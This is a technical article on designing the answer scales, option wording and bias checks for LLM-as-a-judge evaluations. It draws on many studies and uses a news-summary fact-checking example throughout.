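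The original test covered 390 answers, rated by one of the researchers and by a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the researcher's, so they were still useful. Crowd workers with the same instructions followed the researcher's ten levels more evenly, but each of their scores was an average over ten people, and a single worker's scores might have looked as coarse as the judge's.

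Newer judges spread their answers over more levels, though nowhere near 101. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gave a 0–100 scale to DeepSeek, Nemotron and Qwen models. Each used between 33 and 37 different scores, most of them rarely. Just four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's answers. To allow for such uneven use, the paper calculates an effective number of levels,

effective levels = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

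where pᵢ is the share of answers that receive score i. A judge that used eight scores equally often would have eight effective levels. The three models had between 9 and 12.

That is more than three, but the two results measure different things. The ELITR-Bench figure comes from a comparison with human scores, while the effective number of levels only describes how the judge distributes its answers. Even a judge that scored at random would have many effective levels. So the newer models use more of the scale, but it is still unclear whether they recognise more differences in quality.

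Some recent LLM judges use very little of the scale they are given. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. On the 15 gradings the study compared across judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 or 7.5, which turned the scale into pass or fail. Counting the scores reveals this problem, but reading the model's written justifications would not have, because they were coherent legal analyses.

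Judges can also avoid one end of a scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave essays one of the top two of five levels 25% of the time. No judge in one group of five gave those levels more than 9.3% of the time on any of the six qualities it rated. A pass mark of 4 that made sense for the human ratings would fail many more essays under these judges.

Perez Tapia and colleagues used only three levels because of the ELITR-Bench result: 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct and 2 for fully correct, each with a written definition. The judge and a human rater still disagreed on 32 questions about four linked meetings. Both ranked the same system first, but the judge gave it an average of 0.75 and the human gave it 1.03. They ranked the other two systems in opposite orders, although those differences were too small to mean much.

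Even if a judge can recognise only three levels, a ten-point scale may work better than three options. An evaluator can later merge the ten scores into three groups, using labelled examples to choose the cutoffs, whereas with three options the judge chooses them. The better reason for a short scale is that people can define three levels clearly and check whether the judge follows the definitions, which is hard to do with ten.

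### When people can't tell the options apart

Sometimes an extra option is hard to use because the distinction itself is hard to make. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot similar to the summary example. Two language models answered three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then decided for each part whether the model had answered it from the material, made an unsupported claim or held back from answering.

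Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 28. In the other two, the answer included an extra claim. The instructions did not yet cover such answers, so Mohammadi added an option for them. The table gives the agreement in each check, along with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Hand check | Parts with the same verdict | Kappa |
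|---|---|---|
| Before the new option | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| After the new option | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| With written rules for borderline cases | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| With the same rules and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Most of the difficult cases were answers that slightly overstated the material. For example, the material might say that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model would answer with a flat "no". Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell "answered" from "not answered", but had trouble telling "answered" from "answered and slightly strengthened".

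The judge's errors don't explain the whole drop. Mohammadi attributes five of the 12 disagreements in the second check to labelling mistakes, four of them about refusals, and considers another four borderline. The checks also used different answers, and one person wrote both the rules and the labels. Even so, a judge is unlikely to apply a definition reliably when the person who wrote it has trouble applying it.

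The new option was still useful. Once the models were told to stay within the material, they seldom filled gaps, and most of their remaining faults were of the strengthened kind. A judge without that option would have made them look almost faultless. However, results now depend heavily on where each judge draws the line. When neither model had the extra instruction, Haiku as the judge marked its own answers right on 54% of the parts and those of Llama 3.1 8B on 44%. With Sonnet as the judge, the figures fell to 30% and 32%, largely because Sonnet found many more added claims, and the apparent difference between the two models disappeared.

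### Reading the probabilities of the answers

An evaluator can get a graded score from a judge that has only two options. Before a language model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose the judge of news summaries assigns 0.63 to A, for "yes", and 0.27 to B, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score for "yes" is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. The company can rank all 1,000 summaries by this score and put the cut-off anywhere, without having to define intermediate options.

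The same method works on a numbered scale. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to grade 3 and 0.4 to grade 4, its written answer will normally be 3, but the weighted average is 3.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared written answers with weighted averages across four models and several tasks, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

In one test, the judge scored two replies separately from 1 to 9, and it was counted as right if the reply that people preferred got the higher score. On RewardBench, switching from the written score to the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the gain came from pairs whose written scores were tied, which made up 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The average picked the right reply in about 70% of those ties.

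Lengthening the scale from 9 points to 99 did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama had fewer ties but was no more accurate. The probabilities contained useful detail that the longer scale did not add to the written scores.

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging. When GPT-4o explained itself before giving a score, the standard deviation of its probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the explanation had already largely determined the score. The average was then slightly less accurate, at 87.4%, and for Llama its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning did help the smaller models choose directly between two replies. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and many current judges reason by default, so an evaluator should check how much spread remains in the probabilities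 before relying on averaging.

Some models don't provide their probabilities. Yan describes how G-Eval handled this with GPT-4 by sampling its answer 20 times and taking the average. Even when the probabilities are available, a score of 0.70 only ranks a summary relative to others, and doesn't mean that 70% of such summaries are faulty. Measuring how many errors a given cut-off produces requires labelled examples.

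### Counting votes

Votes from several judges can also provide a graded score. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on a phone. Human labellers had marked 53% of the attempts as successful. Six judging methods each answered "success" or "failure". Some looked at the whole recording, others looked mainly at the final screen, and one broke the task into smaller goals. The number of "success" votes gives each recording a score from 0 to 6.

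With GPT-5-mini as the model behind all six methods, the evaluator could choose between these cut-offs:

| Votes needed for "success" | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 12% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% | 4% |

The false positive rates follow from the other figures and the number of successful attempts. If only 10% of the attempts had succeeded, precision would have been about 47% with three votes and 66% with five.

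Voting mostly adds a choice of cut-off and does little to improve discrimination. The best single method with GPT-5-mini had a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 95.1%, about as good as a cut-off of three votes out of six. It used around 3,500 tokens per recording, while the six methods together used more than twelve times as many. Voting is therefore a reasonable way to get a strict verdict, but it uses far more tokens than necessary for a balanced one.

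The differences between the six methods also matter, because repeated votes from one prompt would almost always be unanimous, leaving few scores in the middle. When Wang, Gu and colleagues ran a single method three times on 100 recordings, the verdict changed on only six recordings with GPT-5-mini and four with Gemini 3 Flash.

Asking the judge to rate its confidence as high, medium or low did not work. Whichever model was used as the judge, it reported high confidence in 95–100% of its verdicts and never reported low confidence. A four-option scale from "clearly no" to "clearly yes" also requires the judge to report much the same information about how sure it is, so a judge may use only the two outer options, which would reduce the scale to two options.

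Smaller questions were more useful. The method that broke each task into goals normally required the agent to meet all of them, which gave a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 63.8% with GPT-5-mini. Accepting attempts that met at least 80% of the goals lowered precision to 85.6%, but raised recall to 77.4% and accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%. The news company could do something similar by asking the judge a yes-or-no question about every claim in a summary and counting the unsupported ones. The judge would make only simple decisions, and the count would give the company a graded result.

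### Picking the number

The evidence does not point to one best number of options, but it does suggest an order in which to make the choice:

1. Decide what will happen after each answer. Start with two options if there are only two possible actions and the criterion is clear.
2. If the cut-off may have to change later, first try to get a graded score from the two-option judge. Use the answer probabilities if they are available and still have some spread. Otherwise, split the question into smaller ones or combine the votes of different methods.
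3. Add a third option if there is a middle kind of case that needs its own action or its own count. Write a definition, then have two people label about 30 items separately. If they can't agree on the boundary, the judge probably won't find it either. A neutral option may also attract items that the judge would otherwise have classified correctly.
4. Use four options if the evaluator needs several cut-offs and every item must fall on one side. Keep five to seven points for properties that really come in degrees, such as fluency. A 0–100 score makes sense for ranking items or averaging over many of them, but it is safer to assume about ten levels than a hundred.
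5. Run the judge on a trial batch that includes clear and borderline cases, and count how often it gives each answer. Merge or remove options that it hardly uses.
6. Store the original answers, and fix the cut-off on labelled examples before looking at the results for the models under test.

For the news company, this means keeping its two-option prompt, with the answer probabilities stored next to each letter. If its editors would correct a wrong closing date but not a loose paraphrase, they need to know which one the judge found. A second yes-or-no question, about whether the unsupported claim changes a fact, would probably distinguish the two more reliably than the option "partly".

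## Wording the options

The news company asks the judge whether a summary contains "any claim that the article does not support". A judge could count only plain errors, such as a wrong closing date, or could count loose paraphrases too. The easiest way to specify which is in the words next to each letter. Changing those words can move the cut-off a long way, even when the number of options stays the same.

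### Words that set the cut-off

Suppose an article says that a factory will close in May, cutting 400 jobs, and that its owner is considering closing a second plant. One summary says the factory closes in March. Another says the owner "plans" to close the second plant. A third says the closure "will leave hundreds out of work", but some of the workers might find jobs elsewhere. The table shows how a careful reader might answer under three wordings of option A. Option B is always "anything else".

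| Option A | "March" | "Plans" | "Hundreds out of work" | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is any sign of an unsupported claim | A | A | A | False alarms |
| The summary probably contains an unsupported claim | A | A | B | Neither strongly |
| The summary clearly and explicitly makes an unsupported claim | A | B | B | Misses |

"Any sign", "probably" and "clearly" describe how much evidence the judge needs. "Explicitly" changes the definition of what counts, because it excludes claims that the summary only implies, however sure the judge is that they are there. Replacing "correct" with "fully correct" also changes the definition. An answer that gets two of three parts right is arguable under "correct" but wrong under "fully correct". Such changes alter which verdicts are right, so people have to revise the reference labels too. Otherwise, a judge that follows the new wording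 will seem less accurate than it is.

Adding "clearly" to "unsupported" in option A lowers the number of flags, while adding "fully" to "supported" in option B raises it. A prompt that does both doesn't cover cases in between, such as the summary with "plans", so a judge under forced choice has no guidance on where to put them. Defining one option and making the other "anything else" avoids this.

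"Be strict" is also a poor instruction because it is ambiguous. It can mean accepting fewer answers as correct, as a strict grader does, or reporting more violations, as a strict safety inspector does. If the positive verdict is "contains an unsupported claim", a judge told to be strict may flag more summaries instead of demanding more evidence before flagging one. It is safer to name the error to avoid, as in "do not flag a summary unless you can point to the claim".

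A default for doubtful cases, such as "if unsure, answer B", moves the cut-off more openly, but it only has an effect when the judge identifies a case as doubtful. The judges in the phone-agent test almost always reported high confidence, so such a default might hardly ever apply. A condition that the judge can check in the text, such as "answer A only if you can quote the claim and find nothing in the article that supports it", should work more often.

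### How far judges follow the wording

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), five judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Each judge saw 200 records under two versions of a safety policy that listed the same risks. One version prohibited "any violation" and the other only "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
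|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

All but one of the 516 changes went in the expected direction, so these judges do respond to a stated threshold. It is less clear whether they change the right number of verdicts. Each record in the benchmark has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues drew half their sample from records where the two labels differ, although such records make up only about 10% of the benchmark. People's verdicts would therefore change on about half the sample. By that rough measure, Haiku and Gemini changed too few verdicts and DeepSeek changed too many. All five judges would probably change far fewer verdicts on ordinary material, which has fewer borderline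 cases.

The stated threshold seems to matter more than the tone. When Weng and colleagues softened only "must not" to "should avoid", the four smaller judges changed at most 6.1% more verdicts than when the same prompt was run again.

Some changes that keep the meaning have effects of a similar size. For three of the judges, moving an exception from the middle of the policy to the front changed between 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate. For Gemini, rearranging the sentences changed 10.4%. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest of the five judges, showed no excess over the rerun rate. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe", perhaps because the policy then looked more official. If an evaluator makes a prompt stricter and 5% of the verdicts change, they can't assume that the new threshold caused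 it. Rerunning the old prompt and trying a paraphrase of it would show how many verdicts to expect to change even with the same threshold.

The same experiment offers some evidence that the order of a policy's conditions affects which answer a judge defaults to. Putting the safe conditions first moved three judges towards "safe", although the result was only just statistically significant for two of them.

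Wording has less effect when the question has a sharp answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, the reference answers to maths, science and reasoning problems and asked whether solutions were correct. When they added a persona to the instructions, a "lenient" one that asked for partial credit made one judge accept wrong solutions, and a "strict" one made another reject right ones. But the accuracy of the best judges varied by no more than 0.55% across six personas. A final answer usually either matches the reference or doesn't, so few solutions are close enough to the cut-off for the wording to matter. However, accuracy can stay level while the mix of errors changes, so the cut-offs may still have moved.

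### Detailed instructions and the mix of errors

That happened in the broadest comparison of prompts so far, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They tested ten reasoning models as judges on two kinds of task. In the yes-or-no task, the judges decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct, given the correct answer to each. Three levels of prompt detail, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models made 60 designs. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task, while the longest included rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

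Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, while leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, or wrong answers judged correct, so it can fall without any reduction in false positives. With the longest prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 83% to 29% because the number of correct answers it rejected rose from 4 to 54. The number of wrong answers it accepted also rose slightly, from 19 to 22.

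The counts behind the percentages are more informative. For each prompt, the ten models at both levels of effort gave 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Errors | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Longest | 475 | 249 | 226 |

Going from the shortest to the longest prompt removed about 80 false positives and added 150 misses. That looks like a bad exchange, but the way the reference labels came about makes it hard to trust. When at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. They settled only the other 47 answers by hand. Splitting the errors accordingly gives two different pictures:

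| Source of the label | False positives, shortest → longest prompt | Misses, shortest → longest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the judges (553 answers) | 33 → 20 | 14 → 139 |
| Settled by hand (47 answers) | 297 → 229 | 62 → 87 |

On the answers with hand-made labels, the longest prompt removed 68 false positives for 25 extra misses, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3%. Nearly all the damage was on answers labeled by the judges' own majority vote. Unlike the others, the longest prompt told the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response for a single critical error or missing part. This in effect replaced "correct" with "fully correct". Some of the 139 misses may therefore be cases where a judge properly applied the stricter definition but was outvoted by a majority using the easier one.

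All ten models except Claude Sonnet 5 became less lenient with the longest prompt. Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the reasoning effort. Across all its designs, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly accepted about 208 answers, compared with about 65 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased towards the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Either way, a wording that works well for one judge has to be checked again when the company switches to another.

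Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts, because they cost less and accuracy hardly differs. That is sensible where everyone already agrees on what the options mean, but not for the news company, whose editors would distinguish between "March" and "plans" in a way the model cannot infer. The rating task also supports using more detailed prompts in such cases, since more detail there brought the judges' ratings closer to people's.

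### When zero reads as "neutral"

In the rating task, the same ten models scored 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, on four scales and with three levels of prompt detail. That made 120 designs for each property. Groups of 10 to 15 people had rated every sentence from 1 to 7, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the judges' scores to that range.

Most designs gave scores close to the human averages, except for toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, where the judges' scores were 0.31 points too high on average. On the other three scales, the average size of the bias was 0.10 to 0.13. Changing only the scale shifted one judge's toxicity bias by up to 0.93 points, about 15% of the range.

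Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero is the likely cause. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3 on the −3 to 3 scale. But a judge may read zero as "neutral" and give it to a harmless sentence, and a zero converts to a 4 on the 1 to 7 scale, or "moderately toxic". The sentiment results support this explanation. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and both scales had the same small bias of 0.08 points when used to rate it. Prompts that explained what the scores meant removed most of the toxicity problem.

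A scale for a property that is either absent or present to some degree should start at zero or one, with the lowest number labelled "none". A cut-off at the midpoint of a centred scale would be especially risky, because harmless items could collect at that boundary.

### What strict wording costs

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measured both the gains and the losses from strict wording. The judges compared pairs of answers and could name a winner or answer "tie". A judge has dark current if it names a winner when neither answer is better. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in darkness.

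In an exploratory test, Usami and colleagues wrote answers to ten tasks, each with a checklist of five required points. In some pairs, both answers covered the same points in different words, so the correct verdict was a tie. In others, one answer covered one more point than the other, or one covered all five and the other none. Qwen2.5 32B judged each pair in both orders, first with ordinary instructions and then with strict instructions to call a tie when the answers differed only in wording or style.

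| Pair | Judge's answer | Ordinary wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers | Named a winner | 25.8% | 0% |
| One point apart | Chose the better answer | 94.0% | 50.0% |
| One point apart | Chose the worse answer | 0% | 0% |
| Five points apart | Chose the better answer | 100% | 100% |

The strict wording removed every false preference, but it also turned almost half of the small real differences into ties. A missing point is more than a difference of style, so the judge applied the instruction more widely than it was written. A shift in the cut-off alone would produce roughly these figures. With ordinary wording, the hit and false alarm rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.2. If d′ stayed the same and hits fell to 50%, the judge should have named a winner in fewer than two of the 120 comparisons of equal answers, and it did so in none.

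Usami and colleagues then ran a new test with two judges and 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. To measure dark current, they showed the judges two identical copies of the better answer. Neither judge ever picked a winner between the copies, with either ordinary or strict wording. Strict wording therefore had no false preferences to remove, but it reduced how often the judges picked the better of two different answers, from 82.4% to 58.8% for one judge and from 87.3% to 79.4% for the other.

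This result is stronger evidence of the harm from strict wording than of its benefit. Identical texts are the easiest ties to recognise, and a judge that recognises them may still be swayed by style when two equally good answers differ. The strict prompt required a "material quality advantage", instructed the judge to ignore small differences of style, and made a tie the default ("when evidence is insufficient, select tie"). Any of these three instructions could have caused the loss. The revised paper also warns against treating the effect as only a shift in the cut-off.

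In later runs, other models lost little under strict wording. Averages can still hide poor results on some types of case. In a run of 485 prompts, the judge passed the overall thresholds, but with strict wording it picked the better answer in only 37.7% of the cases that tested whether a response followed precise instructions.

The news company should measure how often the judge raises false alarms before making it stricter. If false alarms are rare, requiring "clear" evidence can only make the judge miss real cases. If they have a common cause, such as harmless paraphrases, an instruction about that cause alone is likely to make the judge miss fewer real cases than a general demand for certainty would.

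### Bias from words, letters and order

An LLM judge can favour an option for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In an early example, *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a small version of Llama 2 whether film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It recognised 100% of the positive reviews but only 15% of the negative ones, which could have reflected a preference for positive answers or for the last option. When they swapped the meanings, the model favoured "(B) Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive answers. It still favoured B when they printed that option first, so the bias was towards the letter itself.

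With "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" instead, the model recognised 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones. Youden's J rose from 0.15 to 0.71 with the same question. The model is old and small, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current judges, but the series of swaps is still a good way to find the cause of a bias.

The words "yes" and "no" can themselves bias an answer. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, an effect of about 10% that psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for this bias on nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, and found a lean towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", so no single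 correction can work for all of them. To avoid overlooking the problem, that paper calculates accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and reports the lower figure.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that the bias is hard to diagnose because a yes-or-no question combines the word "yes", its place in the list and the act of affirming the proposition. Huang separated these three factors using 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. Each model answered both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", with "yes" printed first in some versions and "no" first in others. Further versions used labels such as A and B, so that a model could affirm the proposition without saying "yes".

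Each pull has a value between −1 and 1, where 0 means no effect. Positive values are towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict, and negative values are towards their opposites. Two models without reasoning show how different the causes can be:

| Model | Overall yes/no bias | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull of the affirmative verdict, with A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
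| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When the options are "yes" and "no", Luna looks nearly unbiased and Sonnet 4.5 looks far more biased. Sonnet 4.5's bias almost disappears with neutral labels and a balanced order, but without the words "yes" and "no", Luna tends to affirm whatever the proposition is. On a dilemma where Luna would otherwise affirm half the time, a pull of 0.42 would mean affirming about 71% of the time. For a judge like Luna, replacing "yes" and "no" with letters could make the results worse.

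Reasoning reduced some of these pulls but did not reliably remove them. Luna's pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose, but this drop did not show in its overall yes/no bias, which stayed at about −0.08.

Huang also found that these effects were strongest on dilemmas where a model had no firm view, and faded where it had one. Many moral dilemmas are close calls of this kind, so the figures probably overstate the effects in fact-checking. A judge that has found the wrong closing date is unlikely to deny it because of the letter beside the answer. Its verdicts on loose paraphrases are easier to sway, and those cases determine the working cut-off.

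Each remedy deals with a different pull:

| Change to the prompt | What it reveals or cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Print the options in the opposite order, keeping their letters | Preference for the first or last option | Pull of letters, words and affirming |
| Exchange the letters | Preference for a letter | Pull of words and affirming |
| Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels | Pull of the words themselves | Pull of affirming |
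| Ask the opposite question as well, such as "Is every claim supported?" | Pull of affirming | Any difference in how the judge reads the two questions |

The first two changes can share one extra call if A always comes first, because swapping the descriptions beside A and B reverses both the letter and the position. Averaging the two probabilities for "contains an unsupported claim" cancels most of the letter and position biases, though it can't show which one affected the answer. To save calls, the company could use one version for half the summaries and the other for the rest. That balances the overall rate but doesn't help an individual summary that got the less favourable version.

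When a judge compares two texts, the order of the texts also needs to be balanced. In the exploratory test by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B named a winner in every comparison of equal answers. In 96.7% of the pairs, it chose the same position in both orders, so swapping the answers changed the winner. The figure was 53.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 8.3% for the 32B model. In such a test, swapping the two texts matters more than rewording the options.

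Huang's last remedy is to give the deciding model no options. It writes its decision in its own words, and a second model converts that into a label. When two model families did the conversion, they agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions when both found a clear one. A judge of summaries could write one sentence on the worst claim it found, and a cheap second call could turn that sentence into a letter. The second model would need the same definition of "unsupported" that the editors use.

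### A revised prompt for the summaries

The company could apply most of this with one change of prompt:

> Compare the summary with the article. A claim is unsupported if the article contradicts it or does not contain it. A change of wording that keeps the meaning does not count. Reply with one letter.
>
> A: You can point to at least one unsupported claim
>
> B: Anything else

The options cover every case, avoid the words "yes" and "no", and ask for something the judge can check. The second version of the prompt swaps the two descriptions. Because doubtful summaries fall under B, this wording favours misses over false alarms, which suits estimating a lower bound on the rate of unsupported claims. Editors who want to see every possible error could change option A to "there may be an unsupported claim, even if you are not certain" and accept more false alarms. To choose between the two wordings,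 the company needs labelled summaries to measure how many more false alarms the change causes.

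## What a judge means by a neutral answer

Under the revised prompt, the judge answers B for every doubtful summary. If the news company added "C: Neutral", it would see which summaries the judge found doubtful, but not why. The three-option judge in the running example gave 242 neutral answers, and the calculation treated all of them as meaning a middling amount of evidence. A real judge could also answer C because half the article was missing or the summary made no claim to check.

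### Six meanings of one letter

The earlier article about the factory gives May as the date of the closure and says that the owner is considering closing a second plant. Each item below could lead a judge to answer neutrally when asked whether the summary contains an unsupported claim.

| Meaning | Test item | Does it lie between yes and no? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling degree of the property | The summary says that the owner "plans" to close the second plant | Yes | A rule on how much overstatement counts |
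| Too little evidence | The summary mentions severance pay, and the judge received only the first half of the article | No, the true answer is at one end, but the judge can't see which | The rest of the article |
| Evidence on both sides | The summary says May, as the article's text does, but a photo caption says June | No, there is strong evidence in both directions | A rule on which passage counts, or an option for conflicts |
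| Unclear criterion | The summary calls the closure "a cruel blow", and the article gives no opinion | Nobody can tell until someone defines "claim" | A definition |
| Question does not apply | The summary reads "I can't summarise this article" | No, there is nothing to check | A separate option, or a filter before the judge |
| Reluctance to commit | The summary says that the owner bribed officials, and the article says only that police are investigating | No, the answer is a clear yes | Different wording, or another judge |

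A neutral answer can mean that a fault is minor or that the judge is unsure there is one. A judge can be certain that "plans" is a slight overstatement, or half sure of a serious fault, for instance when the summary adds up job losses at several sites and the judge can't quite follow the sum. Both cases fall between yes and no, the first in severity and the second in strength of evidence, and moving a cut-off handles either.

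Missing evidence is easy to mistake for balanced evidence. In the running example, a neutral answer left the chance of an unsupported claim at the base rate of 10%. A reader without the article would also have to put the chance at 10%. So if people labelled the 242 neutral summaries and found 24 faulty ones, the company still wouldn't know whether the judge had balanced evidence or none.

The neutral option's label affects what a judge means by choosing it. "Partly" suggests a mild fault or a mixture, "not enough evidence" suggests a gap in the material, and "neither" fits nearly everything in the table. Numbers can be just as ambiguous, as with the judges that seemed to read zero on a scale from −3 to 3 as "neutral". Even with a clear definition, some items remain unsettled because careful raters accept both answers.

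### What survey researchers learned from people

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked similar groups of Americans the same survey questions with and without a middle answer. One question was whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay as they were. Offering the middle answer raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra middle answers came from both sides in proportion, so the balance between the sides hardly changed. Kalton, Roberts and Holt found increases of 15 to 49 points in British experiments, but the balance shifted in two of their three tests with three-point scales.

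An evaluator who adds a neutral option to a judge therefore can't assume that the ratio of "yes" to "no" among the remaining answers will stay the same. These experiments also don't show why more people gave a middle answer when they could. Some may have held a middle view all along but had no way to express it, while others may have leaned one way and chosen the middle because it was easier.

For *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) used a British survey of 3,113 people, each of whom answered one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose the "neither" option, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", was then asked whether they had no opinion or an opinion right in the middle. Between 69% and 84% said they had no opinion, and only 13% to 26% said they were neutral. The topics were deliberately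 obscure, so the share without an opinion would probably be lower on familiar ones.

Adding an explicit "don't know" option did not solve the problem. In a second survey, half the respondents saw that option on the card. On the question about the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but "neither" answers stayed at about 24%. The follow-up question showed that roughly three quarters of the people who chose "neither" still had no opinion. The new "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have picked a side.

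Sturgis and colleagues think people say "neither" to avoid admitting ignorance. People who hid a "don't know" this way tended to report more interest in politics or science than those who said it openly, although on one of the three topics the difference could have been due to chance. That motive may not apply to a language model, but the answer is still ambiguous, because "neither agree nor disagree" is true both of someone with no view and of someone in the middle.

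None of this justifies removing the middle option. In a European survey from 1992, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic found that offering it reduced random error in the answers and left their validity unchanged. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) examined six telephone surveys and found that making people pick a side lowered data quality for some types of question. Sturgis and colleagues would also keep a midpoint but give it a better label than "neither".

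Language models, like survey respondents, may not volunteer a middle answer. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt did not mention a neutral answer, so the researchers offered one in all their main tests.

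### When models use the option too often

Models that are given a neutral option may choose it for items they could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every question had a definite answer. When the models could also answer "Unknown", they did so 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%.

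Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often the models chose the option by at most 6.2 points, and moving the option to another place in the list changed it by at most 4.1 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option can trigger these answers without genuine uncertainty. But the results are also compatible with real uncertainty about the question, because a model that sees "True", "False" and "Cerulean" can work out what the third option is for. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

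Ling and colleagues got better evidence by taking the questions that had drawn "Unknown" and asking them again with only "True" and "False" as options. The models got 66.1% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had a usable leaning on many of the questions they had answered with "Unknown". But 66.1% is also well below their overall 79.4%, and further below the roughly 91% they got right on questions they answered "True" or "False" when "Unknown" was available. The models did use "Unknown" for the harder questions, though they used it too often.

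How much did the models know about the questions they avoided? If a model either knows an answer or tosses a coin, and k is the share it knows, then

share right = k + (1 − k)/2,

so 66.1% right means that k is about 32%. Ling and colleagues treat this as a minimum. It is one only if the models did no better than a coin toss whenever they didn't know the answer. They may instead have had a weak leaning on most of the questions and firm knowledge of very few, which would give the same 66.1%.

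The average also hides large differences between models and question sets. GPT-5.4-nano had good reason to be unsure on the harder of the two question sets. It answered "Unknown" 69.4% of the time, and in the rerun it got only 52.5% of those questions right, which is no better than guessing. Ling and colleagues nevertheless treat this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. In the best combination of model and question set, accuracy in the rerun reached 83.4%, so most of the neutral answers there were unnecessary.

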